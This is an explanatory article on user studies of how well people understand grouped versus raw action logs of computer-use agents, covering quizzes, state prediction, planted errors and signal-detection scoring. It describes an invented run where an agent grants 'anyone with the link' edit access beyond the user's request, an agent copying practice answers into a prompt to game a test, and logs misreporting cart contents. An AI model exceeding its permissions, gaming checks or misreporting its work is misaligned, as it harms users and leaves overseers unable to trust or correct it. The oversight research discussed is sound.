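# Testing user understanding of grouped versus raw AI agent action logs

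## What are raw and grouped action logs, and what counts as understanding one?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. A person gives it a task in plain language, and it carries out the task in a browser, a desktop application or the operating system. *Work Agents* (2026) describes a central difficulty as translating the intent of a task into operations that the current screen allows. The agent has to find the right control, act on it, and choose the next move from whatever appears. Someone reviewing the finished work has the reverse problem of using the software's record of these operations to work out what happened to the files, accounts and messages.

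Interfaces show an AI agent's actions in two main forms. A raw log lists every action, while a grouped log shows a handful of steps with names such as "Shared the folder with Dana". Researchers run user studies to find out which form better helps people understand a run and catch what went wrong, and whether grouped logs help with this or only make people feel surer.

### From clicks to a raw log

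A raw log records an agent's individual actions in time order, as the software captured them. Agents work in a loop. In the loop described in OpenAI's *Computer use* guide, the model receives a screenshot and returns one or more actions. The developer's program carries them out and sends back a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the model stops returning actions. The guide lists nine types of action: click, double click, scroll, type, wait, keypress, drag, move and screenshot.

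A single log entry contains little information. For example, one sample action in Anthropic's *Computer use tool* is a left click at the coordinates 512, 742, which does not identify the button or link at that spot. Screenshots and zoomed views have to return an image, but most other actions can return a short text such as "OK". That confirms that the click took place, but not that it had the intended effect. Anthropic also warns that its model Claude sometimes assumes an outcome without checking it. Readers therefore have to infer what changed by looking at later screenshots, if the interface keeps them.

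Raw logs are also long. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for computer-use agents, a run averages 55.1 steps and the longest has 149. The tasks average 9.2 subgoals, or about six steps per subgoal, and not all of those steps advance the task. *HANSEL* (2026), a paper on checking web agents' work after the fact, describes a shopping agent that keeps refining and retrying its searches. The log records every attempt, including its clicks, scrolls and reasoning, although none of them contributes to the final answer.

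Most interfaces show the log alongside other material, such as the agent's plan, its explanations, summaries and screenshots. A trace is everything an interface shows about a run, including the log.

### How actions become steps

A grouped log combines consecutive actions into steps and labels each step by its purpose rather than its clicks. Each of these is called an intent-level step.

Grouping actions does not necessarily show what they were for. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) groups actions that an agent can perform from the same screenshot, such as clicking on a text field, typing and pressing Enter. This grouping is meant to save calls to the model, and the groups need no purpose. *Act2Intention* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, comes closer to showing what actions were for. It defines an intention as an objective that motivates an unbroken run of interface actions, and labels each run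 in ordinary language.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces*, show how a model can find such runs in a recording without knowing the task in advance. Their system first uses a vision-language model to describe what each event changed, based on screenshots from before and after it. A click at coordinates (1900.8, 29.5) becomes "bring the Codex app to the foreground". A language model then joins consecutive events into a "semantic action", which ends when a document or other object has reached a new state. It works backwards through the log because only later events confirm that the state was reached. Finally, it works forwards to join semantic actions into activities that serve one local objective, such as submitting a change request, because the earlier context shows when someone started pursuing the objective.

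The system then builds whole task models from these activities. The finished models matched 74.9% of the observed steps in sessions of human office work, leaving about a quarter unmatched. The strongest earlier method matched 30.3%.

Jiang and colleagues derive their labels afterwards, from evidence on the screen. Labels can also come from the agent. In Google's *Computer use*, each action by a Gemini 3.x model has an "intent" field with the model's reason for it, such as "Click the search box to type the destination." Magentic-UI, an interface for overseeing computer-use agents, takes its steps from a plan that the user can edit before the run begins. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the interface lists individual actions under each plan step and replaces them with a summary when the step is collapsed. An icon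 beside an action leads to the matching screenshot. Drill-down means opening a summary or group to see the raw actions beneath it.

A label written before a click records what the agent meant to do, so readers can't tell from it whether the click hit its target.

### An invented run

In an invented example, a user asks an agent to "move last year's invoices to Archive and share the folder with Dana". There are 12 invoices. The agent takes 12 actions, which a grouped log shows as three steps.

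| Grouped log | Raw log |
|---|---|
| Found last year's invoices | 1. Open the drive<br>2. Search for the invoices |
| Moved them to Archive | 3. Select 11 of the 12 invoices<br>4. Move them<br>5. Open Archive |
| Shared the folder with Dana | 6. Click Share<br>7. Enter Dana's address<br>8. Open the access menu<br>9. Choose "anyone with the link"<br>10. Choose "editor"<br>11. Copy the link<br>12. Message Dana |

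The run contains one error and one harmful action. At action 3 the agent misses an invoice, which stays where it was. At actions 9 and 10 it gives edit access to anybody who gets hold of the link, although the user named only Dana. The grouped log shows neither. Its third label is even true, since Dana did receive the folder. (The raw log is kinder here than a real one would be: a real log might hold a separate click for each selected file, with coordinates in place of names.)

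In the grouped log, the third step also puts actions of very different seriousness under one five-word label, from opening a menu to giving strangers access to the folder. OpenAI advises developers to let an agent move or rename files without asking again if the user's request allowed it, but to have it ask immediately before it changes sharing settings or sends a message to a third party. Under that rule, the agent could go ahead with action 4 but would need the user's consent for each of actions 9, 10 and 12. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction, requiring an explicitly chosen form of oversight for permission changes and outside messages, while a log and a later check may be enough for low-risk navigation.

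### What each level keeps and drops

In *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction*, Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues (2026) present MAP (Multi-level Action Parsing), a scheme that can help locate the loss by labeling the actions in a log at four linked levels. They built it for researchers who compare how people and agents use computers, and did not test it on people reviewing an agent's work, but its definitions are exact enough to trace one action from click to purpose. The table does this for action 9, the choice of "anyone with the link". The labels in the third column are illustrative and were not produced by MAP.

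| Level | What the label keeps | Action 9 | What the label drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | The type of mouse or keyboard input | Primary click | What the click landed on, and why |
| Functions and consequences | What the action did, to what kind of element, and what changed on the screen | Select a menu item; the menu closes | The wording of the menu item |
| Methods | One procedure, the thing it concerns and the kind of application | Edit the Archive folder in a website | Individual menus, retries and confirmations |
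| Goals | The outcome that several methods serve | Share the Archive folder with Dana | How the agent did it, and on what terms |

Fixed rules assign the operations and functions. A language model fills in the rest, choosing most labels from closed lists and wording the goals freely. The closed lists limit how action 9 can be labelled. MAP has 28 labels for consequences, among them open, close and toggle, but none means that somebody gained access to something. Its 13 methods include search, move and edit, but not share. "Edit" is probably the nearest fit, as it covers some changes to settings. The public link would appear at this level only if the model included it in the free-text name of the thing the agent worked on.

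The grouping rules have the same effect. MAP instructs the model not to start a new method when a menu or dialog opens, or when the agent retries, corrects or checks something. Setup and confirmation actions take the label of the procedure they support. This makes sense for comparing procedures, because two people who change the same setting through different menus should count as doing the same thing. It works less well for a reviewer, because the agent's harmful action in the invoice run was its choice from a menu.

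Deciding where one step ends and the next begins is also partly a matter of judgement. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues compared MAP's labels with manual ones on 30 logs containing 2,342 actions. The labels matched for 79.5% of actions on average, and for 63.4% in the dataset with the longest agent runs. Of the 136 method errors they inspected, 93.4% came from placing a boundary differently, and the rest came from naming the same stretch of actions differently. In the invoice run, for example, action 5 opens Archive, which could reasonably be read as the end of moving the files or the start of sharing the folder.

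The researchers also tried to identify which of 18 people and agents had produced a log, using only the features available at a given level. They succeeded 43.3% of the time with functions and consequences and 13.0% of the time with methods. Random guessing would succeed 5.6% of the time. These figures suggest that most of the detail about how somebody did a task is lost between those two levels. They do not measure how many problems a grouped log would hide, because a personal style of working is not an error.

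### Three things a reader may be able to do

"Understanding" a log can mean at least three abilities, and researchers have to decide which one they are testing.

A reader who understands a log may be able to answer questions about what the agent did, in what order, and with which files. *AgentGUI* (2026) tested this with 14 or 15 questions per run, on topics such as the agent's overall activity and the files it produced. The reader may also be able to say what state the run left the files, settings, messages and permissions in. A test of this ability is called a state prediction. The reader may also notice that something went wrong. Researchers can score this only if they also count false alarms, where readers report a problem in sound work.

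Suppose a reader sees only the grouped log of the invoice run. She correctly answers "Archive" when asked where the invoices went and "Dana" when asked who received the folder. She answers "Dana" again when asked who can now edit the folder, but this is wrong, and she has no reason to object to anything. She would get full marks for understanding on a questionnaire with only the first two questions.

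A second reader works through the raw log and correctly reports that eleven invoices are in Archive, one was left behind, and anyone with the link has edit access. He doesn't object, perhaps because he thinks such links are the normal way to share a folder, or because he has forgotten that the request named one person. To notice a problem, he needs to know both what the state is and what it should be, and the log shows only what it is.

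Readers can also make the right decision without understanding what happened. A third reader, who has the grouped log and a count of the actions in each step, finds it odd that sharing a folder with one person took seven actions, and refuses to approve the run. Her refusal is correct, but she cannot say who has access. A study that records only "approve" or "refuse" would record the same result for her as for someone who read the menu choice and understood it.

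Even a user who reads the log correctly may be wrong about the state, because the log itself may be wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed this in a study of twelve employees of a technology firm who used Magentic-UI. One participant, ordering a pizza, added garlic puffs and fries. According to the logs, the agent had added three items to the cart. The participant read this and believed it, but the cart in the browser held two. Answering "three items" would have been correct on a comprehension question about the log but an error on a state prediction.

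### Length against detail

Nine of the twelve participants in the same study found the reasoning text, screenshots and plans too verbose or repetitive, or hard to connect with distinct, meaningful steps. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that a list detailed enough to reveal errors overwhelms its readers, while a summary of the overall process can hide mistakes in carrying it out. The invoice run understates how overwhelming a detailed list can be, because its twelve lines fit easily on a screen. In a run of 55 steps, the *OSWorld-Pro* average, the choice of "anyone with the link" would be one line among many that record scrolling, waiting and failed clicks.

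The second half depends on the labels as much as on the grouping. "Moved 11 of 12 invoices to Archive" and "Gave anyone with the link edit access and sent the link to Dana" are still intent-level steps, and they show both problems. But to write them, the software or agent would have to recognise that the missing invoice and the access setting are worth mentioning, which is close to recognising that they are problems. A label can also be false, which is why *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) examines what agents' own summaries contain.

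Drill-down shows a short list of groups and lets the reader open each one to see the full record. It works if the reader opens the right group. The label "Shared the folder with Dana" nearly repeats the user's request, so the reader can't tell from it that this is the group to open. A reader who opens every group to be safe ends up reading the whole raw log.

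## How do studies test what a reader has understood?

The simplest test is a quiz. Participants read a log, or some other view of an agent's run, and answer questions whose answers the researchers already know. The researchers count the correct answers and often record how long participants take to answer.

A reader's score depends on the questions as well as the log. Research on how programmers read code is a useful guide to what the questions can cover, because a program, like an action log, is a list of small operations whose purpose the reader often has to work out.

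### Five types of question

*Stimulus Structures and Mental Representations In Expert Comprehension of Computer Programs* (Pennington, 1986) distinguishes five kinds of information that a reader can get from a program. Operations are the individual actions, and control flow is the order in which they happen. Data flow is what happens to one object as it passes through the program. State is the set of conditions that hold at a given moment, and function is the program's purpose.

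Most of this also applies to instructions in plain English, as Pennington showed with a recipe for spaghetti carbonara. The recipe's function is to make the dish. Its control flow is the order of the steps, such as heating the water before starting the noodles. Its data flow is where the ingredients go, such as half of the cheese going to the table and half into the egg mixture.

People can read an agent's log in the same way. The table has one question of each type about the invoice run, in which the agent left one invoice behind and let anyone with the link edit Archive.

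| Type | Question | Correct answer | Reader of the grouped log | Reader of the raw log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | Did the agent copy a link? | Yes | Cannot tell | Finds it at action 11 |
| Control flow | Did the agent choose the access level before it messaged Dana? | Yes | Cannot tell, as both actions are inside one step | Compares actions 10 and 12 |
| Data flow | Did all 12 invoices end up in Archive? | No | Would probably answer yes | Works it out from actions 3 and 4 |
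| State | When the message went out, could people other than Dana use the link? | Yes | Would probably answer no | Works it out from action 9 |
| Function | Was part of the run meant to give Dana access? | Yes | Finds it in the third label | Works it out from actions 6 to 12 |

Pennington tested 80 professional programmers on eight 15-line extracts from working programs. They saw each extract three times, for 90 seconds at a time, and answered yes-or-no questions from memory. They got 15% of the operations questions wrong, 21% of those on control flow, 28% on data flow, 30% on state and 34% on function. (Guessing would have produced about 50%.)

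The programmers did best on questions about what the code stated directly. A single line usually contains a whole operation, but to see that a program computes an average they had to connect lines from different places. Similarly, readers of a raw log can see each click but have to infer its purpose. State questions took the programmers longest, and Pennington concluded that people find state hard to work out from a program. Raw logs may present the same difficulty, which matters because the state of the files and permissions is often what a user most needs to know.

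### How the mix of questions can decide the result

Grouped logs give readers an advantage on function questions, because the labels contain many of the answers, while raw logs give readers an advantage on operations questions.

The mix of questions on a quiz can determine which log format appears better, as some invented figures show. Suppose that readers of a grouped log answer 90% of questions about purpose and 40% of questions about single actions correctly, while readers of the raw log answer 60% and 80% correctly. On a quiz with eight questions about purpose and two about single actions, readers of the grouped log would average 80% and readers of the raw log 64%. With two questions about purpose and eight about single actions, the averages would be 50% for the grouped log and 76% for the raw log. A single overall score would hide the reason for the difference, so researchers need to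 report results for each type of question separately.

Even then, the result may depend on a few particular questions. Half of Pennington's programmers worked in the language FORTRAN and did better on control flow, while the other half worked in COBOL and did better on data flow. This contrast was statistically reliable when she treated the programmers as a sample of all programmers, but not when she treated the questions as a sample of all the questions she could have asked, even though she had nine or ten of each type. A quiz with two or three questions of each type is much more vulnerable to this problem.

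What people understand also depends on why they are reading. Burkhardt, Détienne and Wiedenbeck, in *Object-Oriented Program Comprehension*, distinguish a reader's picture of the text from their picture of the situation it describes. In Pennington's scheme, operations and control flow belong to the first picture, and data flow and function to the second. Burkhardt and colleagues found that novice programmers did not build a strong picture of the situation on their own, but could when their task required it. Pennington observed a similar shift when she had 40 of her programmers modify a 200-line program. As *Expert Programming Knowledge* recounts, they afterwards understood more about function and data flow, and apparently less about control flow.

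Participants who expect a quiz may read a log differently from users who have to decide whether to accept an agent's work. Researchers can reduce this difference by asking for the decision before giving the quiz.

### The AgentGUI study

*AgentGUI* presents an interface for watching and steering long-running agents, and compares it with Hermes Dashboard, the viewer that comes with the agent used in the study. Eight participants each used both interfaces, so that differences in skill and reading speed between people would largely cancel out.

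The agent had worked on two research tasks, which were to train an image classifier and to improve a prompt for answering medical exam questions. The researchers recorded two runs of each task and wrote 14 or 15 questions per run, with about two or three in each of five categories:

- what the agent did overall
- how long it spent on each activity
- what files it produced
- what it did in the terminal
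- what went wrong during the run and why

Each participant answered questions on one run from each task, using AgentGUI for one and the dashboard for the other. Half started with AgentGUI. No one saw the same run twice, so participants could not carry answers from one interface to the other.

Participants took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 seconds with the dashboard (p = 0.023). They answered 93% of questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard (p = 0.031). Part of the difference in accuracy comes from one participant who scored 50% with the dashboard, where the other seven must have averaged about 84%. Participants also reported less mental demand, effort and frustration with AgentGUI.

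Both interfaces contained the same five categories of information: messages, tool calls and their results, timing, files and terminal output. This makes the study unusually useful, because AgentGUI's advantage did not come simply from including a category that the dashboard lacked. AgentGUI did present some of the information more conveniently. It has a chart of how the agent spent its time, while dashboard users have to work this out from the message times. On questions about timing, participants were 59 seconds faster with AgentGUI (p = 0.008). All eight participants must have been faster, because the test that the researchers used cannot otherwise give a p-value that low with a group of that size.

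However, the study did not compare grouped and raw logs. AgentGUI's activity feed separates reasoning, tool requests and responses, so it sorts entries by type rather than purpose. The study's results show that rearranging a record can help people find things in it, but they don't show that grouping entries into steps by intent would have the same effect.

The quiz also measures looking things up more than judging the agent. Participants had five minutes to explore each interface, and the quiz then told them where to find the relevant information. That was a sensible way to keep unfamiliarity with the interfaces from distorting the comparison. But a user who reviews an agent's work gets no such guidance or list of questions. She has to decide for herself that the sharing settings are worth checking, which a participant who is asked "Who can edit the folder?" doesn't have to do.

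Such a quiz can miss whether participants would object to what the agent did. In one of the four runs, the agent copied the answers to the practice questions into the prompt it was improving, which its instructions did not allow. The prompt then scored 100% on the practice questions and 42% on the real test. A participant could correctly state which files the agent had produced and how long it had taken without objecting to any of this. One of the questions about what went wrong may have touched on the copying, but the study's scores cover speed and correct answers, not whether participants would have rejected the run.

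Writing the answer key was also difficult, even though the question writers could study the runs for as long as they wanted. The study had fewer than 61 questions. Afterward, the researchers dropped one because it had no correct answer and accepted additional answers to two others because the run could be interpreted in more than one way.

### A quiz on coding agents

In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) used a similar quiz to test VibeTrace, an interface for following coding agents. VibeTrace divides a run into cards, one for each subtask or helper agent. Each card shows every action as an icon in a flow diagram, with failed actions in red. The researchers compared these diagrams with the ordinary text output of OpenCode, the agent that VibeTrace is built on.

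Twenty people with experience of coding agents each answered ten multiple-choice questions, five using VibeTrace and five using the text output. Each question was about a different run and asked what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. Participants answered 95% of questions correctly with VibeTrace and 76% with the text output. They took 44.0 seconds per question with VibeTrace and 99.7 seconds with the text output.

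These results are better evidence about finding failures than about noticing bad decisions. Red marks help people locate an action that the software reported as failed, so questions about where errors occurred favor VibeTrace. In the invoice run, though, nothing would have been marked red, because all 12 actions would have succeeded, including the one that opened the folder to strangers.

A red mark does not show how much a failure matters, either. In a separate trial, one user found three red actions in a run that was supposed to produce a web page. The first came from a temporary limit on web searches and had no lasting effect. The other two failed because the agent lacked permission to write files, which was why there was no web page. The user learned this from a summary at the end of the run, not by opening all three actions. Yet when Yan and colleagues interviewed 12 developers before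 building VibeTrace, the developers doubted the reliability of summaries that agents write about themselves and preferred to see the observable actions.

### Why ratings are not enough

Some researchers ask people how well they understood a run instead of testing them. *Atlas* (2026) asks participants which of two interfaces better supported them in six activities, such as telling what the agent decided and why. In *Graph of Trace* (2026), experts gave average ratings of 4.43 to a diagram of an agent's work and 2.51 to raw dialogues, logs and source code, but the first rating was for interpretability and the second for usability, so they don't measure the same thing.

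Ratings can show whether people like an interface, but they may be a poor measure of understanding. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested whether several kinds of explanation made people better at predicting an AI model's decisions, and also asked people to rate the explanations. The ratings did not predict how much an explanation helped. A combination of four kinds of explanation received some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve people's predictions.

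### From predicting a model to predicting a state

Hase and Bansal's test comes from research on explainable AI, which tries to make the decisions of AI models understandable to people. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed testing explanations by forward simulation, in which a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is right. They also proposed counterfactual simulation, in which the person works out what change would alter the model's output.

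Researchers still use both tests. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), participants estimated an AI's prediction in one task and altered an input to change the prediction in another. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies counterfactual simulation to the explanations that language models give for their own answers.

State prediction applies the same idea to an agent's run. Readers are given the log instead of an explanation, and they predict the resulting state instead of the model's output. The run is already over, so "prediction" here means working out a state that exists but that the reader has not seen.

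Hase and Bansal used several controls that a test of state prediction also needs. Their participants first saw examples of a model's decisions without explanations and predicted its output on new cases. They then saw the same examples with explanations and predicted again. Before seeing the explanations, they were right 63% of the time on film reviews and 71% of the time on people's incomes. Without that baseline, Hase and Bansal could have mistaken ordinary guesswork for an effect of the explanations. Only one of the five kinds of explanation clearly helped with the income data, by 11 percentage points, and none clearly helped with the reviews.

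They also balanced cases where the model was right with cases where it was wrong. Otherwise, participants could have done well by giving the correct answer and assuming the model had found it too. Someone reading an agent's log can take the same shortcut by assuming the agent did what the user asked, and they will be right about every run that went well.

Hase and Bansal tested people on different cases from those they had explained, because an explanation can give away the model's output. This control does not carry over to logs, because the reader is supposed to find the answer in the log. A reader who sees "anyone with the link" in the record and understands it has used the log as intended.

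### Freezing the screen

The other source of state prediction is research on situation awareness, which began with fighter pilots. *The influence of user interface design on task performance and situation awareness* describes Mica Endsley's model, which divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is in one's surroundings, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. In the invoice run, a reader might perceive that the agent chose "anyone with the link", comprehend that strangers can now edit the folder, and project that anyone Dana forwards the message to will be able to change the invoices.

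Endsley also developed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique to measure this. Researchers stop a simulation, often at random times, blank the display and ask questions about the situation, as *Cognitive States Matter* describes for driving. They then compare the answers with the actual state of the simulation. In *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, researchers stopped a flight simulator at six set points and asked 38 questions in all. Participants had to turn to the right to write their answers, so they could not see the flight displays.

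A finished log doesn't change, so freezing it means hiding it while the reader answers questions. If the log stays open, a question about permissions prompts the reader to look for permissions, and the test measures whether she can find the answer once she knows what to look for. If researchers hide the log, she can answer only from what she took in while reading. They could also ask each question twice, first with the log hidden and then with it open. A reader who is wrong the first time and right the second has overlooked something in the log.

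Hiding the log while asking questions also tests memory, so a careful reviewer who would have rechecked a setting before approving the run may answer incorrectly. Repeated questions can also change what participants look for. Someone who has been asked about permissions once is likely to look for them in the next log. Researchers can vary the topics, or use only a participant's first run to measure what she noticed unprompted.

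Researchers also have to choose what to ask. In *Do team and task performance improve after training situation awareness?*, which studied intensive care teams, experts identified the main goals of each session and the questions followed from those goals. An invoice user's goals would lead to questions about where the files are and who can open them. But *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* warns that earlier measures for drivers may rest on researchers' own assumptions about what awareness is. In a study of logs, the same problem would mean leaving out a question about a side effect because nobody thought to ask it. Software can partly solve this by listing what changed.

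### A procedure for state prediction

There appears to be no study from 2025 or 2026 in which readers of agent logs predict the resulting state under different log formats. In *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), participants predict which of three agents they will prefer and then read replays of the agents' work, but they don't predict what state an agent will leave the computer in.

Researchers could put together a suitable test from the methods above:

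1. Save the state of the computer and the relevant online accounts before and after the run. Take both copies from the files and accounts themselves, because a log can be wrong, as it was about the shopping cart that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed.
2. List every difference between the two copies. In the invoice run, 11 files have a new location, Archive has a new access setting and Dana has a new message.
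3. Write questions about things that changed and things that did not. The twelfth invoice belongs on the list because it stayed where it was. Without such items, a reader could get full marks by assuming that everything had changed.
4. Give the same questions to a separate group who see only the user's request. Their answers show how much people can guess without a log.
5. Subtract this group's score on each question from the score of the people who read a log. What remains is the log's contribution.

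The group without a log needs the same instructions and answer choices as everyone else. If only the other participants know that some runs contain errors, they may do better simply because they are more suspicious.

### "Who can now open Archive?"

In a hypothetical example, only the user can open Archive before the run. The saved copies show that afterwards the user and anyone with the link can open it. Participants choose between "only the user", "the user and Dana", "everyone at the user's company" and "anyone with the link".

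Somebody who has read only the request, "share the folder with Dana", will probably choose "the user and Dana". Somebody who has read the grouped log probably will too, because its label adds nothing about access. The researchers also need a sound version of the run, in which the agent gives access to Dana alone, to see whether readers of the raw log are extracting information or just expecting the worst. The table shows invented results for both versions.

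| What participants saw | Correct when anyone with the link had access | Correct when only Dana was added |
|---|---|---|
| The request only | 10% | 90% |
| The request and grouped log | 10% | 90% |
| The request and raw log | 65% | 85% |

In the version with the public link, readers of the raw log score 55 percentage points higher than they could by guessing, while readers of the grouped log score the same as guessing. In the sound version, readers of the raw log score five points lower than guessing, perhaps because some of them misread the menu choice. A study that used only sound runs would report that readers of the grouped log did better, by 90% to 85%, although they had learned nothing about access that they had not already assumed.

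The subtraction has a limit of its own. When 90% of people can guess an answer, even a perfect log can add only ten points, so gains on easy and hard questions are not directly comparable. One remedy is to divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

(score with the log − score without it) ÷ (100 − score without it)

For the raw log and the public link, this is (65 − 10) ÷ (100 − 10), or 61%. The measure becomes unstable when the score without a log is close to 100, because one or two participants answering differently can then change it greatly. It is better to leave such questions out of the comparison.

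The wording of a question also affects what it can test. The answer to "Can Dana open Archive?" is "yes" in both versions of the run, so it cannot show whether a reader knows about the public link. "If Dana forwards the link to a friend, can the friend open Archive?" has a different answer in each version, but it strongly hints at what might have gone wrong. To learn what readers had worked out for themselves, researchers should first ask "Who can now open Archive?" without answer choices, and ask about the friend only afterwards.

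## How are errors and harmful actions planted in logs, and how is detection scored?

Readers can correctly predict the final state of a run and still miss a problem in it. To test whether readers notice problems, researchers show them runs that contain errors or harmful actions and count how often readers object. The researchers have to know the right answer for each run. They can select runs in which an agent failed, edit a problem into a run that went well, or script a run from scratch.

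### Real, edited and scripted runs

Planted errors can differ from the mistakes that agents actually make. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 619 failed runs by six computer-use agents to their root causes. Mistakes in planning and perception, such as using records from the wrong year or misreading a quantity, made up 57.3% of these causes, while execution errors, such as invalid clicks, made up 19.1%. In an older dataset whose makers had inserted the errors, execution errors made up an estimated 71.2%. A study that planted mainly misclicks would therefore test readers on a minority of the errors they are likely to meet.

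Real failures have a less certain answer key than planted ones. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) collects failed runs by teams of AI agents. Under its guidelines, annotators had to pick one responsible agent and one decisive step, were allowed "some subjectivity", and took doubtful cases to discussion and a vote. A real run may also contain several errors, so a reader who disagrees with the answer key may be thinking of a different error. In the runs that Hu and colleagues used, experts repaired unrelated earlier mistakes until one root cause remained. This made the answers clearer but the runs less authentic.

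When researchers plant an error in a run, they know where it is. *Aegis* (2025) describes two ways to plant one in a successful run, either by changing what the agent reads before it acts or by replacing a correct action with a faulty one. In the invoice run, researchers could start from a version in which the agent shares Archive with Dana alone, and change that setting to "anyone with the link". They would then need to rerun the remaining actions. If they only edited that line of the log, a later screenshot would still show a private folder, and readers could spot the contradiction without understanding the access setting.

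*Aegis* kept an edited run only if the edit made the agent fail. Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 edited runs described in *ReCast* (2026), used the same rule. This rule ensures that each error matters to the outcome, but it leaves an unusual selection of errors. *VERSE* (2026) inserted single faults into 297 solved runs and found that only 35.7% caused a failure. The share ranged from 99.2% for duplicating a retry loop to 0.4% for cutting off part of the agent's context.

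The rule can also remove harmful actions that do not stop the agent from completing the task. Dana can open Archive through the public link, so a check that tests only her access would count the invoice run as a success and discard it. Such runs are among the most important for a study of oversight, because the user's goal is met and nothing prompts the user to check the agent's work.

Scripted runs offer the most control. Researchers can include problems that are rare or hard to provoke, and write a problem-free version of the same run that differs in a single action. *ATBench* (2026) contains synthetic runs, some with risks that take effect only later. People rated the runs' realism at 4.09 out of 5 on average, but the paper warns against assuming that the mix of runs matches what deployed agents produce. Scripts may also leave out the failed clicks and repeated searches that make real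 logs tedious, which would make raw logs seem easier to read than they are.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises controlled research on oversight for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks. One compromise is to model errors on real failures and edit them into other real runs. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) does this for the position of errors. In a collection of real failed runs, the decisive errors came early, so the researchers built one set of edited runs with mostly early errors and, for comparison, two other sets with errors in the middle or near the end.

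### What makes a problem hard to notice

Two studies can both plant "a sharing error" and set their readers very different tasks. The table shows four choices that affect the difficulty.

| Choice | Easier version of the invoice run | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Actions needed to see the problem | The agent opens Archive to anyone with the link, although the request named only Dana | The user said to keep the payroll file private. The agent moves it into Archive and later shares Archive with Dana |
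| Visible failure | An error message appears when the agent moves the invoices | The agent misses an invoice, but every action succeeds |
| Place in a group | The access choice has a step of its own | The access choice is the fourth of seven actions in the sharing step |
| Group label | "Shared Archive by public link" | "Shared the folder with Dana" |

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) calls a violation local if a reviewer can see it in the action itself, and cumulative if the reviewer has to relate the action to earlier ones. The payroll version is cumulative because moving a file into Archive and sharing Archive with Dana are each harmless alone. A grouped log puts the two actions in different steps, so a reader who opens only one step will not find the problem.

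Problems that show up immediately are also easier to detect than most real ones. Hu and colleagues recorded when each error first became evident in the run. The median delay was 17 steps, and of the errors that became evident at all, 60% did so only at the final step.

The group label can determine the result of a comparison before anyone takes part. If the sound and harmful versions of the invoice run have identical labels, readers who never open a group cannot tell them apart. If the harmful version's label mentions a public link, those readers may do as well as readers of the raw log. To prevent this, researchers can have the same software or person label both versions without knowing which one contains the problem. They should also report how many readers opened the group.

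### Detection, false alarms and sensitivity

Researchers need to include sound runs in the test, because a reader who refuses every run catches every problem and would otherwise look like a good reviewer. The most useful sound run is a near copy of the harmful one, as in the state-prediction example. If the sound runs were shorter or simpler than the others, readers could sort them by length or complexity without looking for problems.

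The detection rate is the share of problem cases that readers flag or refuse. The false alarm rate is the share of sound cases that they flag or refuse. Signal detection theory uses both rates to measure how well readers distinguish problem cases from sound ones, separately from how readily they object. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains the theory step by step. Applied to logs, the theory assumes that each run arouses some suspicion, and that a reader objects when her suspicion passes a threshold. Problem runs arouse more suspicion on average, but some sound runs arouse more than some problem runs. Readers can therefore catch more problems either by telling the runs apart better or by lowering their threshold.

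Sensitivity (d′) measures how well they tell the runs apart, and the criterion (c) measures the threshold:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½[z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into the point on the bell-shaped normal curve below which that percentage of the curve lies, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means readers flag sound and problem runs equally often. A negative c means they lean towards objecting, and a positive c means they lean towards accepting.

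In an invented example, two groups of readers catch the same share of problems:

| Readers | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw log | 80% | 40% | 0.84 − (−0.25) ≈ 1.1 | −½(0.84 − 0.25) ≈ −0.3 |
| Grouped log | 80% | 10% | 0.84 − (−1.28) ≈ 2.1 | −½(0.84 − 1.28) ≈ 0.2 |

In this case, readers of the grouped log are much better at telling runs with problems from runs without them, but a study with only problem runs would show a tie. Readers of the raw log may be objecting to retries and failed clicks that did no harm.

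One weakness of the formulas is that d′ is independent of the threshold only if readers' suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for sound runs and runs with planted problems. That is doubtful for logs, because planted problems can range from obvious to almost invisible, while sound runs may differ less. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that the assumption can be tested with graded ratings but not with yes-or-no answers, so researchers could ask readers to rate how sure they are that something is wrong.

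Second, z is infinite at 0% and 100%, and readers can easily score either when they see only a few runs. Researchers replace these values with less extreme ones, but their rules differ. For N cases, one common rule replaces 100% with 1 − 1/(2N), while the online tutorial *Signal Detection* gives 1 − 1/N. A reader who judges six problem runs and six sound runs without a mistake gets a d′ of 2.8 under the first rule and 1.9 under the second.

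*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the same theory to people who check AI outputs for inaccuracy and unfairness. For agent logs, the theory is especially useful for explaining what happens when problems are rare or when readers expect them.

### How common problems are and what readers expect

Hossain and colleagues made half of their cases malicious, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Someone who uses a reliable agent may see dozens of good runs for every bad one.

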